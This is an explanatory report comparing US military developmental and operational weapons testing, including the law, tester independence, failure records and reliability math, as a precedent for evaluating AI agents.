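# Developmental and operational testing of weapons as a precedent for evaluating AI agents

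## How the US military separates developmental from operational testing

The US Department of Defense tests a major weapon in two ways before buying it in quantity. In developmental testing, the developer, or someone working on its behalf, tests everything from components to full prototypes against technical specifications. In operational testing, an independent organization tests the complete system with typical users in realistic conditions. By law, with some recent exceptions, a major weapon cannot enter full-rate production, when it is manufactured in quantity, until it has gone through an operational test and Congress has received a report on the result.

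American law has long required a field test before the military mass-produces a weapon, on the assumption that tests of the parts don't predict the behavior of the whole well enough. Tests of parts come early, while a redesign is still cheap, and an engineer can repeat them hundreds of times. A field test with troops comes late, is expensive, and may yield only a handful of trials. The question of when tests of the parts can replace a test of the whole also arises for systems other than weapons.

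### One weapon through the sequence

The Lapwing, a fictional weapon used here as an example, is an Army truck that carries a small radar, a control screen and a rack of eight missiles for shooting down drones. A radio links it to the air-defense network of the brigade it protects.

Under the Department of Defense's current rules, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), test planning for the Lapwing starts when the program starts. The program manager, who is in charge of developing it, sets up a working group that includes the chief developmental tester, a representative of the operational testers, future users and intelligence staff. Together they write a master plan that lists the tests, their methods, costs and limits, and the decisions the results will inform.

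The company that builds the Lapwing tests the parts first. It shakes the missile's seeker on a vibration table, fires rocket motors on a static stand after freezing them overnight, and runs the radar software on recorded drone tracks. Each part must meet its specification to pass. For example, the motor has to ignite at minus 40 degrees, and the radar has to pick up a drone of a given size at a given distance. The company then joins the parts into subsystems, tests those, and builds a prototype.

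Government developmental tests follow, usually on a military range. Contractors and the government both conduct developmental testing, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Company technicians and government specialists, who know the equipment's weak spots better than soldiers will, typically operate it. The test article, the exact item and configuration under test, changes with the design. It may be a radar on a trailer one month and a whole truck with half of its software six months later. The standard of success stays technical throughout. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes the aim of developmental testing as ensuring that a system can meet its design requirements. Failure at this stage is ordinary and even welcome, since the engineers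 can fix the part and run the test again. The program manager uses the results to judge whether the design is ready for the next step. The results also inform the decision to build a first small batch, which the Pentagon calls low-rate initial production.

Operational testers start work before developmental testing ends. Early in the program they may carry out an early operational assessment, which can consist entirely of analyzing design documents and early data. Later they may run an operational assessment, in which soldiers try out pre-production trucks. They can also watch developmental tests and ask to reuse the data. The Department of Defense instruction allows reuse only if the testers have a formal process for deciding which data qualify and re-examine accepted data when later hardware or software changes may have affected them. For a program like the Lapwing, none of this early work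 can replace the full operational test.

The main field test uses trucks from the first small batch. Before it begins, the Army has to certify that the Lapwing is ready. Its reviewers check the developmental results, the unresolved technical risks, the safety certifications and the entrance criteria set in the master plan. They also check configuration management, that is, whether anyone can state exactly which version of each part and program is on the trucks. The review is sensible because the Army would learn nothing new if a fault the engineers already knew about stopped the test on its second day.

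The main operational test, called the initial operational test, comes next. The law requires it before a major weapon goes into full-rate production, and the Army's operational test agency runs it. For some weeks, an ordinary air-defense battery trained on the Lapwing drives, hides and repairs it, and fights with it against drones flown by a team that plays the enemy. The battery works through rain, dust and radio jamming. The testers base its work on a mission profile, which describes the tasks, conditions and stresses the system is expected to face and their proportions, such as the number of hours on the move, hours on watch and night raids.

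At this stage, workers must assemble the trucks using the parts, tools and manufacturing processes that the company intends to use for full-rate production. The trucks must carry the intended production version of the software, and the battery must work from checked drafts of the maintenance manuals it will later have in the field. The test must also run end to end, with every other system that the Lapwing needs to work, including the brigade's network. If the testers lose or fail to gather required data, the test is incomplete unless the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation waives the requirement.

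Passing is harder to define in an operational test than on the vibration table, because the standard is a judgment about a mission. Even deciding what counts as a failure takes interpretation. *Operational Testing and System Acquisition*, a chapter of a 1998 National Research Council study, describes the scoring conference, in which six to eight people, including testers, evaluators and representatives of the program manager, make that decision for each incident. Suppose a soldier puts the wrong fuel into a Lapwing's generator and the radar goes dark during a raid. An engineer checking the generator against its specification would reasonably throw that trial out. In an operational test there is a good case for keeping it, since tired soldiers do make that mistake and a real raid can't be rerun.

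After the test, the agency that ran it and the Director's staff each analyze the data independently. The Director then reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and a senior acquisition official decides on full-rate production. The National Research Council described a process in which the board advising on this decision also weighed the developmental results and matters such as cost and changes in the threat.

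After the Lapwing enters service, follow-on tests check whether the Army has corrected the faults found earlier. They are also needed when the system changes, its performance slips, or it faces a new mission, environment or threat. The same instruction calls for more frequent follow-on testing of systems that keep evolving, and lists software-intensive and AI-enabled systems as examples.

### What the testers judge

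Three words recur in every operational test report, and all three have a narrower sense than in ordinary speech.

A system is operationally effective if it can accomplish its mission when typical troops use it in the expected conditions. For the Lapwing, that means the brigade's positions survive drone raids. How many targets the missile can hit from a fixed stand on a clear day is only one factor.

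A system is operationally suitable if it is reliable, maintainable and supportable enough for use in the field. The two judgments can differ. A Lapwing that downs nine drones in ten when it works is effective, but if each truck spends half its life waiting for a spare part that only the factory can fit, the brigade has in practice half the defense it paid for, and the system is unsuitable.

Survivability is the system's capacity to avoid, withstand and recover from attack, including shellfire, cyberattack and jamming. The Department of Defense instruction divides the evaluation into susceptibility (how easily an enemy can find and hit the system), the vulnerabilities in its design once it has been hit, its ability to recover and resume the mission, and injuries to its crew. A separate live-fire law, section 4172 of Title 10, requires realistic tests of survivability and lethality. Testers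 must fire at the complete, combat-ready system unless the Secretary of Defense certifies a waiver, which allows them to substitute component tests combined with validated models and, where appropriate, combat data.

All three depend on the conditions of use as well as the hardware. The same truck could be effective in open desert but not in a city, or suitable for a battery with two trained mechanics but not for one with none. This is one reason testers cannot reach an operational verdict from the specification sheet alone, however thorough it is.

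### Why "developmental" does not mean "components only"

Both developmental and operational testing can involve either a complete weapon or a part of one. In the last months of developmental testing, the Lapwing is a complete truck that fires complete missiles at flying drones. The legal definition of operational testing, in section 139 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, covers the field test of a weapon or of a "key component" of one, so an operational test of a component is legally possible.

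Several things change at once between a late developmental test and the initial operational test. Soldiers replace specialists, weather and an opponent replace a controlled range, production trucks replace prototypes, the system is judged against a mission instead of a specification, and different people run the test.

The developmental-operational gap is the difference between a system's measured performance in developmental and in operational testing. The size of the gap alone does not show how well tests of parts predict the performance of the whole, because the gap can have several causes. Suppose the Lapwing hits 90 percent of its targets on the range and 60 percent with the battery. Some of the lost 30 points may come from assembly itself, for instance if the radar interferes with the brigade's radios. But some may come from the soldiers, from an enemy team that flies its drones lower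 than the range tests did, or from a change in the seeker between prototype and production. If the range tests already used a whole truck, the 90 percent prediction did not rest on tests of single parts, and the failed prediction was from one test of the whole to another. Separating these causes takes a test that varies one of them at a time, or a careful inquiry into each failure.

### How the testers became independent

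The argument against letting developers also run operational tests is about incentives, which the National Research Council describes in what it admits are stylized terms. Program managers earn promotion by getting their programs to the next milestone, so they have strong reasons to keep to the schedule and put off fixing deficiencies. Their staff also have a reason to withhold bad news from legislators, who might delay or end the program in response.

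The same analysis concedes to the developers that full disclosure can lead legislators to cancel a sound weapon. A program office may know that a flaw is fixable, but legislators cannot verify that assurance and have good reason to distrust it. The case for independent testers therefore holds even if everyone is honest, because the people who know most about a weapon are also the people whose careers depend on its approval.

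Until the 1970s, each service planned, ran, graded and reported its own operational tests under its own procedures, with little outside supervision. In the late 1960s, critics increasingly objected that the test agencies often answered to the organizations that developed the weapons, lost staff quickly, and were separated by layers of bureaucracy from the chiefs of staff who needed their results. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a group of outside experts, documented these arrangements in its 1970 report. In 1971 Congress passed Public Law 92-156, which required the Pentagon to begin reporting operational test results to Congress. The Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign operational testing to field commands that were independent of both the developers and the eventual users and reported directly to the service chief. Because the testers are independent of the users, the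 command that hopes to receive the weapon does not grade it, although soldiers operate it during the test.

The services' operational test agencies are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. Some services separate the two kinds of testing more fully than others. GAO notes that each military department divides test responsibilities among its organizations differently, and that the Army's command carries out both developmental and operational tests.

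These agencies still belong to the services that want the weapons. In 1983 Congress put another body above them, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, here called the operational test office). The source note to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* dates the founding law to September 24 of that year. According to the National Research Council, a primary motivation for creating the office was Congress's recognition in the early 1980s that program staff had an incentive to conceal unfavorable data. The Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun only in 1985, so the cancellation cannot have prompted the law, though popular accounts often trace the office to that gun's failure.

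### What the law requires

Two sections of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces, carry most of the weight.

Section 139 establishes the office and has the President appoint its Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The President may remove the Director but must give Congress the reasons. The Director can take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and the office is independent of every official responsible for acquisition. It has access to all the records it considers necessary and can send observers to any operational test. The section also forbids the Pentagon to give the Director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond advice, so that the Director doesn't have to judge a weapon the office helped to develop.

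The Director must report to Congress every year by January 31. If the report is classified or otherwise restricted, Congress must receive an unrestricted version at the same time. The section does not require the office to publish anything on a website. In August 2026, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had taken down all its public reports.

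Congress amended section 139 in December 2025 to give the Director a new first duty, which is to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. The amendments left the sentence on independence from acquisition officials unchanged, and the two provisions could conflict when a test threatens a schedule. The amendments also require the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office had 45 authorized civilian positions in January 2026, about half as many as in May 2025.

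Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon program may not proceed beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational test is complete. Congress enacted the section in 1989 as section 2399, the number older documents use, and a reorganization of the Code gave it its present number in 2022. The test cannot begin until the Director has approved the test plan, including its funding, in writing. Afterwards, the Director must report an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are "effective and suitable for combat". The congressional committees receive the report exactly as the Secretary received it, though the Secretary may attach comments.

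The section also bars employees of the Lapwing's manufacturer from helping to conduct the initial operational test, except in work that the Pentagon plans for them to do when the system is used in combat. Company technicians may repair the radar during the test, for example, only if they will also repair it in the field. A company that helped to develop, build or test the system for the Pentagon may not help to set the criteria for collecting data or assessing performance, unless its only role was testing on the government's behalf.

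Section 4171 also excludes any assessment based exclusively on computer modeling, simulation, or analysis of design documents from counting as an operational test. Simulation can still supplement the field test.

The law requires the Director's report to reach Congress before the final decision on full-rate production, but it does not require the report to be favorable. The Department of Defense makes the decision and may lawfully buy a weapon that the Director has judged unsuitable. Even so, the National Research Council observes that the provision has led many officials to treat operational testing as a final exam, after which weapons that pass go into production and those that fail are terminated or developed further. The law also does not stop the Pentagon from using the first batch in operations before the production decision. If that happens, the Director only has to report as soon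 as practicable.

Another weakness is that the program being tested pays for the test. The National Research Council points out that when funds are short, program staff prefer to spend on development, so the programs in the deepest trouble may have the smallest testing budgets. The Director can help counter this by rejecting an underfunded test plan, but only after receiving it.

In December 2025, Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to create an alternative pathway that lets programs proceed without a master plan or an initial operational test. The order is in Section 218 of Public Law 119-60, a note to the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. On this pathway, the service responsible for a program follows a single strategy that merges developmental and operational testing and collects data continuously from prototypes and fielded systems. For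 programs that the operational test office oversees, the Director keeps unrestricted access to the raw data and evaluates the programs independently, but cannot require a particular test plan or insist on approving tests in advance. The pathway covers programs that the Secretary designates, as well as new programs for software and associated hardware.

A serious argument for the change is that a weapon whose software changes every month has no final configuration to evaluate in one big test, and a verdict on last spring's version may be of little use by autumn. But the change also removes the fixed event at which someone other than the developer must test the complete system with ordinary users before funding is released. A military program to buy an AI agent as software would probably fall under the new rules.

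### The corresponding terms for AI

AI systems also have parts and wholes, but the terms for them are less settled than the Pentagon's. A model is the trained AI network without tools or surrounding software. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. An agent is a model together with its scaffold, able to take actions over many steps. The assembled system is one or more agents as deployed, together with their tools, users and setting. Testing the model alone is informative, but it differs from testing the assembled system, just as testing the Lapwing's radar on its trailer differs from testing the whole battery in the rain.

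An inability argument is a safety argument that an AI system is acceptable because it cannot do a specified dangerous thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network. Weapons testers usually worry that a system such as the Lapwing will do worse in the field than in its developmental tests. An inability argument fails in the opposite case, when the assembled system does better than tests of the model suggested because a scaffold supplied the tool or the extra attempts that the model lacked. Testers who rely on such an argument therefore depend on elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a system can give, and a low score obtained without that effort is weak evidence of inability.

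## What test records show about the gap between the two kinds of test

Officials certify a weapon as ready before its initial operational test, so its performance in that test is evidence of how reliable the developmental results are. The evidence is rough because officials sometimes certify a weapon they expect to do badly. Between a quarter and four fifths of weapons fell short, depending on who counted and what they counted.

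### How many weapons fell short

In 2007 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board why so many weapons were failing. The board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) charted the initial operational tests of fiscal 2001 to 2006 and found that about half of the programs completing such a test since 2000 had fallen short on effectiveness, suitability or both. A Pentagon official gave the same figure to an industry conference that October. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008) added that suitability failures reached 80 percent for some kinds of equipment. This briefing presented the board's findings, so it is not independent confirmation.

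Other counts cover longer or later periods. *Cost of Unsuitability* (Lo, Balaban and colleagues, 2008), a study for the operational test office, cites one that begins in 1984. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) collects several counts of weapons that missed their reliability requirements. In *Test and Evaluation for Reliability*, Freeman and Dickinson cite a 2015 assessment by their employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government. The newest figures come from DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

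| Period | What they counted | Share that fell short | Criterion for falling short | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2006 | 136 systems | 26% (36) | Unsuitable | Lo and colleagues |
| Since 1985 | 170 systems | 30% | Required reliability not demonstrated | National Research Council |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests of the costliest programs | 80% | Reliability below requirement | National Research Council |
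| 1997–2006 | The Army's costliest systems | About two thirds | Reliability below requirement | National Research Council |
| 2000 to about 2007 | Programs completing an initial operational test | About 50% | Not both effective and suitable | Defense Science Board |
| 2006–2011 | 52 systems | 50% | Reliability below requirement | National Research Council |
| 2006–2011 | The same 52 systems | 30% | Unsuitable | National Research Council |
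| 2015 assessment | Systems under Pentagon oversight | About 50% | Reliability below requirement | Freeman and Dickinson |
| Fiscal 2016–2024 | 167 systems | 47% (78) | No "effective" rating | DOT&E |
| Fiscal 2016–2024 | 159 systems | 52% (82) | No "suitable" rating | DOT&E |
| Fiscal 2025 | 11 systems | 64% (7) | No "effective" rating | DOT&E |
| Fiscal 2025 | 13 systems | 77% (10) | No "suitable" rating | DOT&E |

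These figures measure different things, as the 52 systems of 2006 to 2011 show. Half missed their reliability threshold, but the operational test office judged only 30 percent of the 52 unsuitable, and the Pentagon cancelled none. Reliability is only one part of suitability, which also includes safety and training, and an evaluator may decide that troops can tolerate a reliability shortfall.

The Defense Science Board's figure of one half reflects a stricter standard, because it counts every program that missed either rating. From 2016 to 2024 the office rated 48 percent of systems suitable, so at most about 48 percent could have earned both ratings. If the two ratings were unrelated, the share would be about 26 percent. By the Board's standard, then, the later period was at least as bad as the earlier period that had alarmed the Pentagon. Part of the difference may come from partial ratings,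 which the table counts as falling short. In fiscal 2025, four of the seven systems without an "effective" rating were rated partially effective.

The records also use different denominators. The Navy's figures in the Defense Science Board report look much better, with 85.6 percent of results effective and 67.4 percent suitable between fiscal 1999 and May 2007. But the Navy counted test events, 264 in all, so a system tested several times could appear several times. It also matters how long each test lasted, because a system that has "not demonstrated" its required reliability may have had too short a test.

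Some of the counts are hard to reconcile. The *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's fiscal 2004 report lists 36 of 126 systems since 1983 as less than suitable. Lo and colleagues cite a count through 2006 of 36 of 136. If both counts are right and use the same definition, all ten added systems must have been suitable, although DOT&E had found seven of 14 unsuitable in fiscal 2004 alone. The same introduction attributes to the Defense Science Board a 2000 finding that 80 percent of systems did not reach half their required reliability. The National Research Council reports that 20 percent of tests from 1996 to 2000 met the requirement in full. If both figures describe the same tests, no system landed between half the requirement and all of it, which is hard to believe.

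The apparent sharp decline in fiscal 2025 is based on few systems. If each system still had a 53 percent chance of being rated "effective", the rate over the previous nine years, a result as bad as that year's four in 11 would occur by chance about one time in five. For suitability, a result of three in 13 or worse would occur about one time in 17, which is more suggestive of a decline. The pool of weapons also changed. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 that year, through completed tests, cancellations, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary. Those removals could have raised or lowered the rates. In ten of its 28 evaluation reports for the year, the office also had too little data to judge at least one of effectiveness, suitability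 and survivability.

The annual reports are still available, although the office removed its public reports. POGO, a group that monitors government, found on August 17, 2026 that only the links to the annual reports were gone, and it has posted copies.

### Surprises and known faults

A weapon's failure in an operational test is not always a surprise. In 2011 members of Congress complained that programs were discovering problems in operational tests that they should have found or fixed earlier, and the operational test office (DOT&E) began tracking where the problems came from. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* gives the most detailed account, covering the 48 programs that had some form of operational test in fiscal 2014.

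Fifteen of the 48 programs showed no problem serious enough to hurt the office's assessment, and four of those had delayed the test to make repairs first. Eight had only new problems, 15 had only problems that were already known, and ten had both. So in 30 of the 48 programs, the operational test revealed no new serious problems.

The office also counted the problems themselves and found 69, of which 42 were already known and 27 were new. It judged that 11 of the new ones, about one in six of all the serious problems, could not have been found before the operational test, usually because they needed realistic combat conditions and ordinary troops. The office has a professional interest in showing that operational tests are indispensable, so it had little reason to understate this number. However, developmental testers had missed 16 problems that they could have found, and one serious fault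 can make a weapon useless.

The Defense Science Board had described the same pattern in 2008. Developmental testing often revealed reliability shortfalls that the program lacked the time or money to fix. The official who certified the weapon as ready for operational testing usually knew the risk, but major suitability problems rarely delayed the test because money was short, maintenance had low priority and commanders wanted new equipment quickly. In such cases, developmental testing had correctly predicted the operational result.

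There is also some evidence that good developmental results carry over to operational tests. In a survey of programs, the Institute for Defense Analyses found that those that set and met reliability criteria for entering the operational test were far more likely to reach their required reliability in it. One such criterion was a result in the last developmental test that matched the program's planned rate of improvement. Programs that set and meet such criteria are probably better run in other ways too, so the survey can't show that the criteria caused the success. But knowing whether a weapon met the criteria can still help a program manager predict whether it will pass.

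### The same weapons in both tests

Measuring the gap between developmental and operational tests requires a score from each for the same weapon, so counting failures is not enough. An unpublished chart by Ernest Seglie of the operational test office, which the National Research Council reproduces, gives both scores for 44 of the Army's costliest systems, from 1995 to 2004. Each system's two tests were fairly close together in time and used the same reliability measure, some version of the mean time between failures. Otherwise, a difference between the scores might only reflect a redesigned weapon or a new definition of failure.

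The chart has one bar for each system. Its height is the logarithm of a ratio:

log (reliability in developmental testing ÷ reliability in operational testing)

A bar of zero means the two tests agreed. Suppose the fictional Lapwing runs 100 hours between failures in developmental testing and 50 in operational testing. The ratio is 2, and its base-10 logarithm is about 0.3. If the results were reversed, the ratio would be one half and the logarithm about −0.3. A doubling and a halving therefore look equally large on the chart. A plain ratio scale would squeeze every system that did better in operational testing between zero and one.

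The bars have four colors, according to whether the system met its reliability requirement in each test:

- Red marks systems that met it in developmental testing and missed it in operational testing.
- Black marks systems that missed it in both.
- Green marks systems that met it in both.
- Brown marks systems that missed it in developmental testing and met it in operational testing.

The color and height of a bar show different things. Suppose the Lapwing's requirement is 100 hours. If it reaches 105 hours in developmental testing and 95 in operational testing, its bar is red even though there is almost no gap. If it reaches 400 and then 110, the bar is green even though reliability fell by nearly three quarters. The developmental result would have given a manager who only wanted a pass or fail the wrong answer in the first case and the right one in the second.

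Brown systems reverse the usual pattern, scoring below the requirement in the developmental test and at or above it in the operational test. If both tests applied the same requirement, a brown system must have a negative bar. Engineers may have fixed a fault between the tests, or the developmental test may have strained the equipment more than the mission did. If a test was short, the improvement could also be luck. A rule that stopped every weapon with a poor developmental score would have stopped these systems too, and an adjustment that always lowers the developmental score will sometimes be wrong.

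The best figure for the usual size of the gap is in the operational test office's fiscal 2004 introduction. Reliability appeared to be two to four times worse in operational tests than in developmental tests, and in some cases more than ten times worse. If the gap were threefold, a Lapwing that ran 150 hours between failures on the range would run 50 hours with the troops, so it would comfortably pass a 100-hour requirement in the developmental test and badly fail it in the operational test.

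Predictions made outside government testing have been even less accurate. DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010), a memo to the Pentagon's acquisition staff, lists Army equipment from a 2009 trial with soldiers. The supplier of a networking kit had predicted 1,615 hours between failures serious enough to abort its operation. The requirement was 112 hours, and the result was 33. For a ground sensor, the prediction was 4,187 hours, the requirement 105 and the result 25. The memo gives no basis for the suppliers' predictions, and it was written to list bad cases, so these ratios of prediction to result, about 50 and 170, are not typical. Still, both products fell short of requirements that their suppliers had predicted they would far exceed.

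### How a turret's share of failures rose from 8 to 60 percent

At a National Research Council workshop, Paul Ellner of the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Agency described how the developmental and operational tests of a turreted vehicle differed. In the developmental test, contractor technicians operated the vehicle while it stood still and drew electricity from the base. In the operational test, military personnel drove it around and it ran on its own power.

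The turret accounted for 8 percent of the vehicle's failure rate in the developmental test and 60.4 percent in the operational test. An engineer with a limited repair budget would have given the turret low priority after the developmental test and top priority after the operational test.

Part of the difference came from how much the testers had used each function. They could correct for that without running another test, by reweighting the results to match the mission profile. For each condition *i*, such as rough ground, they divide the number of failures *nᵢ* by the hours *Tᵢ* that the test spent in that condition. This gives a failure rate for each condition. They then weight each rate by *wᵢ*, the share of mission time that the profile assigns to the condition, and add them up:

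reweighted failure rate = Σ *wᵢ* × (*nᵢ* ÷ *Tᵢ*)

Ellner's example was a vehicle that would spend 80 percent of its missions on rough ground but only 10 percent of its test runs there. With invented counts of six failures in 100 hours on rough ground and nine in 900 hours on smooth ground, the raw result is 15 failures in 1,000 hours, or one every 67 hours. The separate rates are 0.06 failures per hour on rough ground and 0.01 on smooth ground. Weighted for the mission, the rate is 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.05, or one failure every 20 hours. Weighting the same test data for the mission therefore makes the estimated failure rate more than three times as high.

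The turret's share is the sum for turret failures divided by the sum for all failures. For Ellner's vehicle, reweighting raised that share from 8 percent to 23.9 percent. The full gap, from 8 percent to 60.4 percent, was 52.4 percentage points, and reweighting closed 15.9 of them, or about 30 percent.

The share of the gap that reweighting closed depends on the scale. For every 100 failures elsewhere on the vehicle, there were about 9 turret failures in the developmental test, 31 after reweighting and 153 in the operational test. Reweighting multiplied the developmental figure by 3.6, but the operational figure was still nearly five times as high. On a logarithmic scale, reweighting closed about 45 percent of the gap.

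Reweighting can only change how much each recorded hour counts. If the vehicle never moved during the test, there is no failure rate for driving to weight. The formula also assumes that, in a given condition, a turret fails at the same rate whoever operates it and whatever powers it. Vehicle power, vibration and soldiers could each have raised the rate, but all three changed at once, so the example can't show how much each contributed to the gap that remained after reweighting.

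### Four causes and their remedies

The National Research Council names four likely causes of the gap. The first is that developmental tests use highly trained operators. The Army made this worse by losing testers with recent field experience. According to the Defense Science Board, it cut the soldiers on its developmental testing staff from 1,836 to 61 between 1991 and 2007. The Council accepts that ordinary troops are hard to schedule for every test, so it suggests lending early versions to military units, which would try them out and report what broke, much as users do with beta versions of software.

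Developmental tests also tend to leave out the enemy. A truck crew under attack brakes, turns and changes frequency in ways it would not on a quiet range, and this wears out equipment. The Council proposes using modeling and simulation to reproduce some of the stresses of evasive action.

Scripted events are another cause of the gap. The operators often know what will happen next and can prepare for it. This is the easiest cause to remove, since testers often have no reason to tell operators what is coming.

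The last cause is that simulations replace some of the weapon's functions in developmental tests. The Council thinks this may be why faults in the connections between subsystems, or between systems, often appear first in operational tests. A simulated radio sends the messages its programmers expected, in the format they expected. The Council recommends that the contractor run a realistic test of the full system before delivering it to the government for developmental testing. This is in some tension with the Council's advice to simulate the enemy when a real one is missing, because a simulated enemy will have the same weakness if its designers leave out something a real enemy does.

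Of the four causes, only simulated functions relate directly to the difference between testing parts and testing a whole system. Expert operators, the lack of an enemy and a fixed script would make even a complete production weapon look better than it is.

The Council also proposes that a weapon not enter operational testing until its estimated reliability under realistic conditions equals its requirement. To meet that rule, program staff would have to test the repaired system as a whole rather than rely on a paper study of a planned fix. Ellner proposed what he called balanced testing, in which each period of a developmental test puts as much cumulative stress on the equipment as the same period of the mission would.

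Alternatively, testers can leave the developmental test as it is and allow for the expected drop in operational testing. They can set the developmental target above the requirement, or estimate the drop from past programs, for instance with Bayesian methods that combine the two kinds of data. The Council recommends a database of paired results to support such estimates. Ellner pointed out that a higher target can only help so much, because no weapon can score above 100 percent in a developmental test, and even a perfect score is meaningless if the test cannot provoke the failures that occur in use. More hours of testing his turret vehicle while it was parked on base power might have produced a very precise estimate of how it performed in that condition, without showing how it would perform in use.

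### Chance, selection and weak designs

Some of the measured gap may come from how testers collect data. One problem is that short tests produce few failures. Freeman and Dickinson give the example of a system that must run 100 hours between failures. It fails five times in a 723-hour test, which gives an estimate of about 145 hours, but the 80 percent confidence interval runs from 78 to 297 hours, so the true figure could well be below the requirement. A 7,052-hour test with 49 failures gives almost the same estimate, but its interval of 119 to 175 hours is narrow enough to establish that the system meets the requirement.

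Tests of that length are often impractical. Freeman and Dickinson calculate that a system designed to be twice as reliable as required has an 87 percent chance of demonstrating the required reliability in a test ten times as long as the required time between failures. If its designers aimed for only one and a half times the requirement, the test must be about twice as long again to give the same chance. Many operational tests are shorter than this, so some systems that "did not demonstrate" their reliability may have been reliable enough.

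Noise of this kind affects both tests in the paired comparison. If two identical tests each produced about five failures on average, their reliability estimates would differ by a factor of two or more about a third of the time. A single tall bar on the 44-system chart therefore proves little. But chance should make operational results better about as often as worse, and the operational test office reported that they were generally worse, so chance does not explain the overall pattern.

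Selection alone could produce a gap between developmental and operational results. For example, 100 versions of the Lapwing truck might each have a true average of one failure every 100 hours, regardless of who drives them or where. In a 500-hour developmental test, they would average five failures each. If only those with four or fewer went on to the operational test, about 44 would qualify, having averaged three failures each, or one every 166 hours. In the operational test, they would fall back to their true average of about one every 100 hours. Their developmental scores would look inflated by two thirds, although nothing about the trucks or the tests had changed.

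The size of this effect depends on how strict the selection was. If weapons with poor scores rarely had to wait, as the Defense Science Board found, lucky scores made little difference to which weapons went forward. Selection of this kind is also unlikely to produce gaps of four or ten, and it doesn't obviously explain how 8 percent of a vehicle's failures could become 60 percent. It probably accounts for a small part of the gap. The sample is a more serious limit, because all 44 systems belonged to the Army and date from one decade. It also excludes programs that the Army cancelled before an operational test.

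Operational test scores also don't fully predict how a weapon will perform. The National Research Council notes that operational tests are too short to reveal metal fatigue, ageing and other effects of long use, and that their results depend partly on the particular vehicles or missiles tested. A weapon could therefore score the same in developmental and operational tests and still perform worse than expected after five years in service.

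The Defense Science Board instead attributed the failures to programs that were badly set up from the start. In the late 1990s Congress cut the workforce that managed weapons programs, and the Pentagon dropped many of its military standards. Most programs also gave up reliability growth, the practice of testing a design continually from early development and fixing each fault as it appears. The timing of these changes is consistent with the drop in the share of major operational tests that met their reliability requirements, from 41 percent in 1985 to 1990 to 20 percent in 1996 to 2000. Programs that had used reliability growth in the 1980s increased their mean time between failures fourfold on average. The board concluded that "no amount of testing will compensate" for a poorly planned reliability program.

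Poor design is a good explanation of why weapons failed, probably better than any fault in the tests, but it explains the gap less well. A badly designed weapon should break down in both tests and appear on the 44-system chart as a black bar of modest height. A gap can open only if something differs between the tests. Poor design may make that difference matter more, since a fragile turret can survive on a parked vehicle but break on a moving one, while a sturdy turret survives on both.

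The Air Force's C-17 transport program acted on an early warning. Lo and colleagues report that in January 1993 the aircraft's developmental tests showed only 0.23 flight hours between repairs, well short of the planned improvement. They estimate that the program spent about $580 million, in 2007 dollars, on reliability between 1991 and 1994. The figure was 0.88 hours by the end of the initial operational test in June 1995, and the office rated the aircraft suitable. Lo and colleagues wanted to know whether fixing reliability problems early generally works better than fixing them late, but they found very few other programs that had identified and fixed such a problem before the operational test.

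## What component results can mathematically predict about a whole system

Engineers may have hundreds of test results for each part of a new weapon before they assemble it. To predict how the whole weapon will perform from those results, they need a model of how the parts combine. Even the simplest models show how accurate results for the parts can lead to a wrong prediction for the whole, and whether that prediction will be too high or too low.

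### When every part has to work

In a series system, the whole fails if any one part fails. Maranzano and Spall (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests*, give the standard rule. If *r₁* to *rₘ* are the chances that each part works on a given mission, and the parts fail independently of each other, then

system reliability = *r₁* × *r₂* × … × *rₘ*

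Suppose the Lapwing, a fictional truck, has twenty parts that must all work, and each works on 99 missions in 100. If the parts fail independently, the truck's reliability is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. It fails on nearly one mission in five, even though every part does very well in bench tests.

The parts also have to work together. A chain of twenty parts has nineteen interfaces, such as a plug, a bracket, or a message format that the radar writes and the launcher reads. If each part works on 99 percent of missions and each interface on 99.5 percent, reliability falls to 0.99²⁰ × 0.995¹⁹, or about 0.74. Engineers can't measure the interface between the radar and the launcher by testing each one separately, however many times they do it.

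Nineteen may also be too few. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, and two parts with no cable between them can still affect each other through heat, vibration or radio noise. If every pair had a 0.5 percent chance of causing a failure, the truck's reliability would be about 0.32. Few engineers would expect trouble from every pair, but they can't learn from component tests which pairs to worry about.

Maranzano and Spall treat such omissions as model error, which they add to the prediction as a separate term:

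true reliability = reliability predicted from the parts + model error

More component tests make the prediction more precise but don't reduce the model error. Testers who run only whole-system trials avoid this error because they don't need the model, but they usually have few trials, so chance affects their estimate more.

The Lapwing's model error is about 0.07, so even unlimited component tests would leave the reliability estimate wrong by that much. About 35 field trials of the whole system would give an estimate with a typical chance error of the same size. But if the interfaces lowered reliability by only 0.01, it would take about 1,550 field trials to match perfect knowledge of the parts. Component tests can therefore replace many field trials when the model is nearly right, but engineers need some field trials to find out whether it is.

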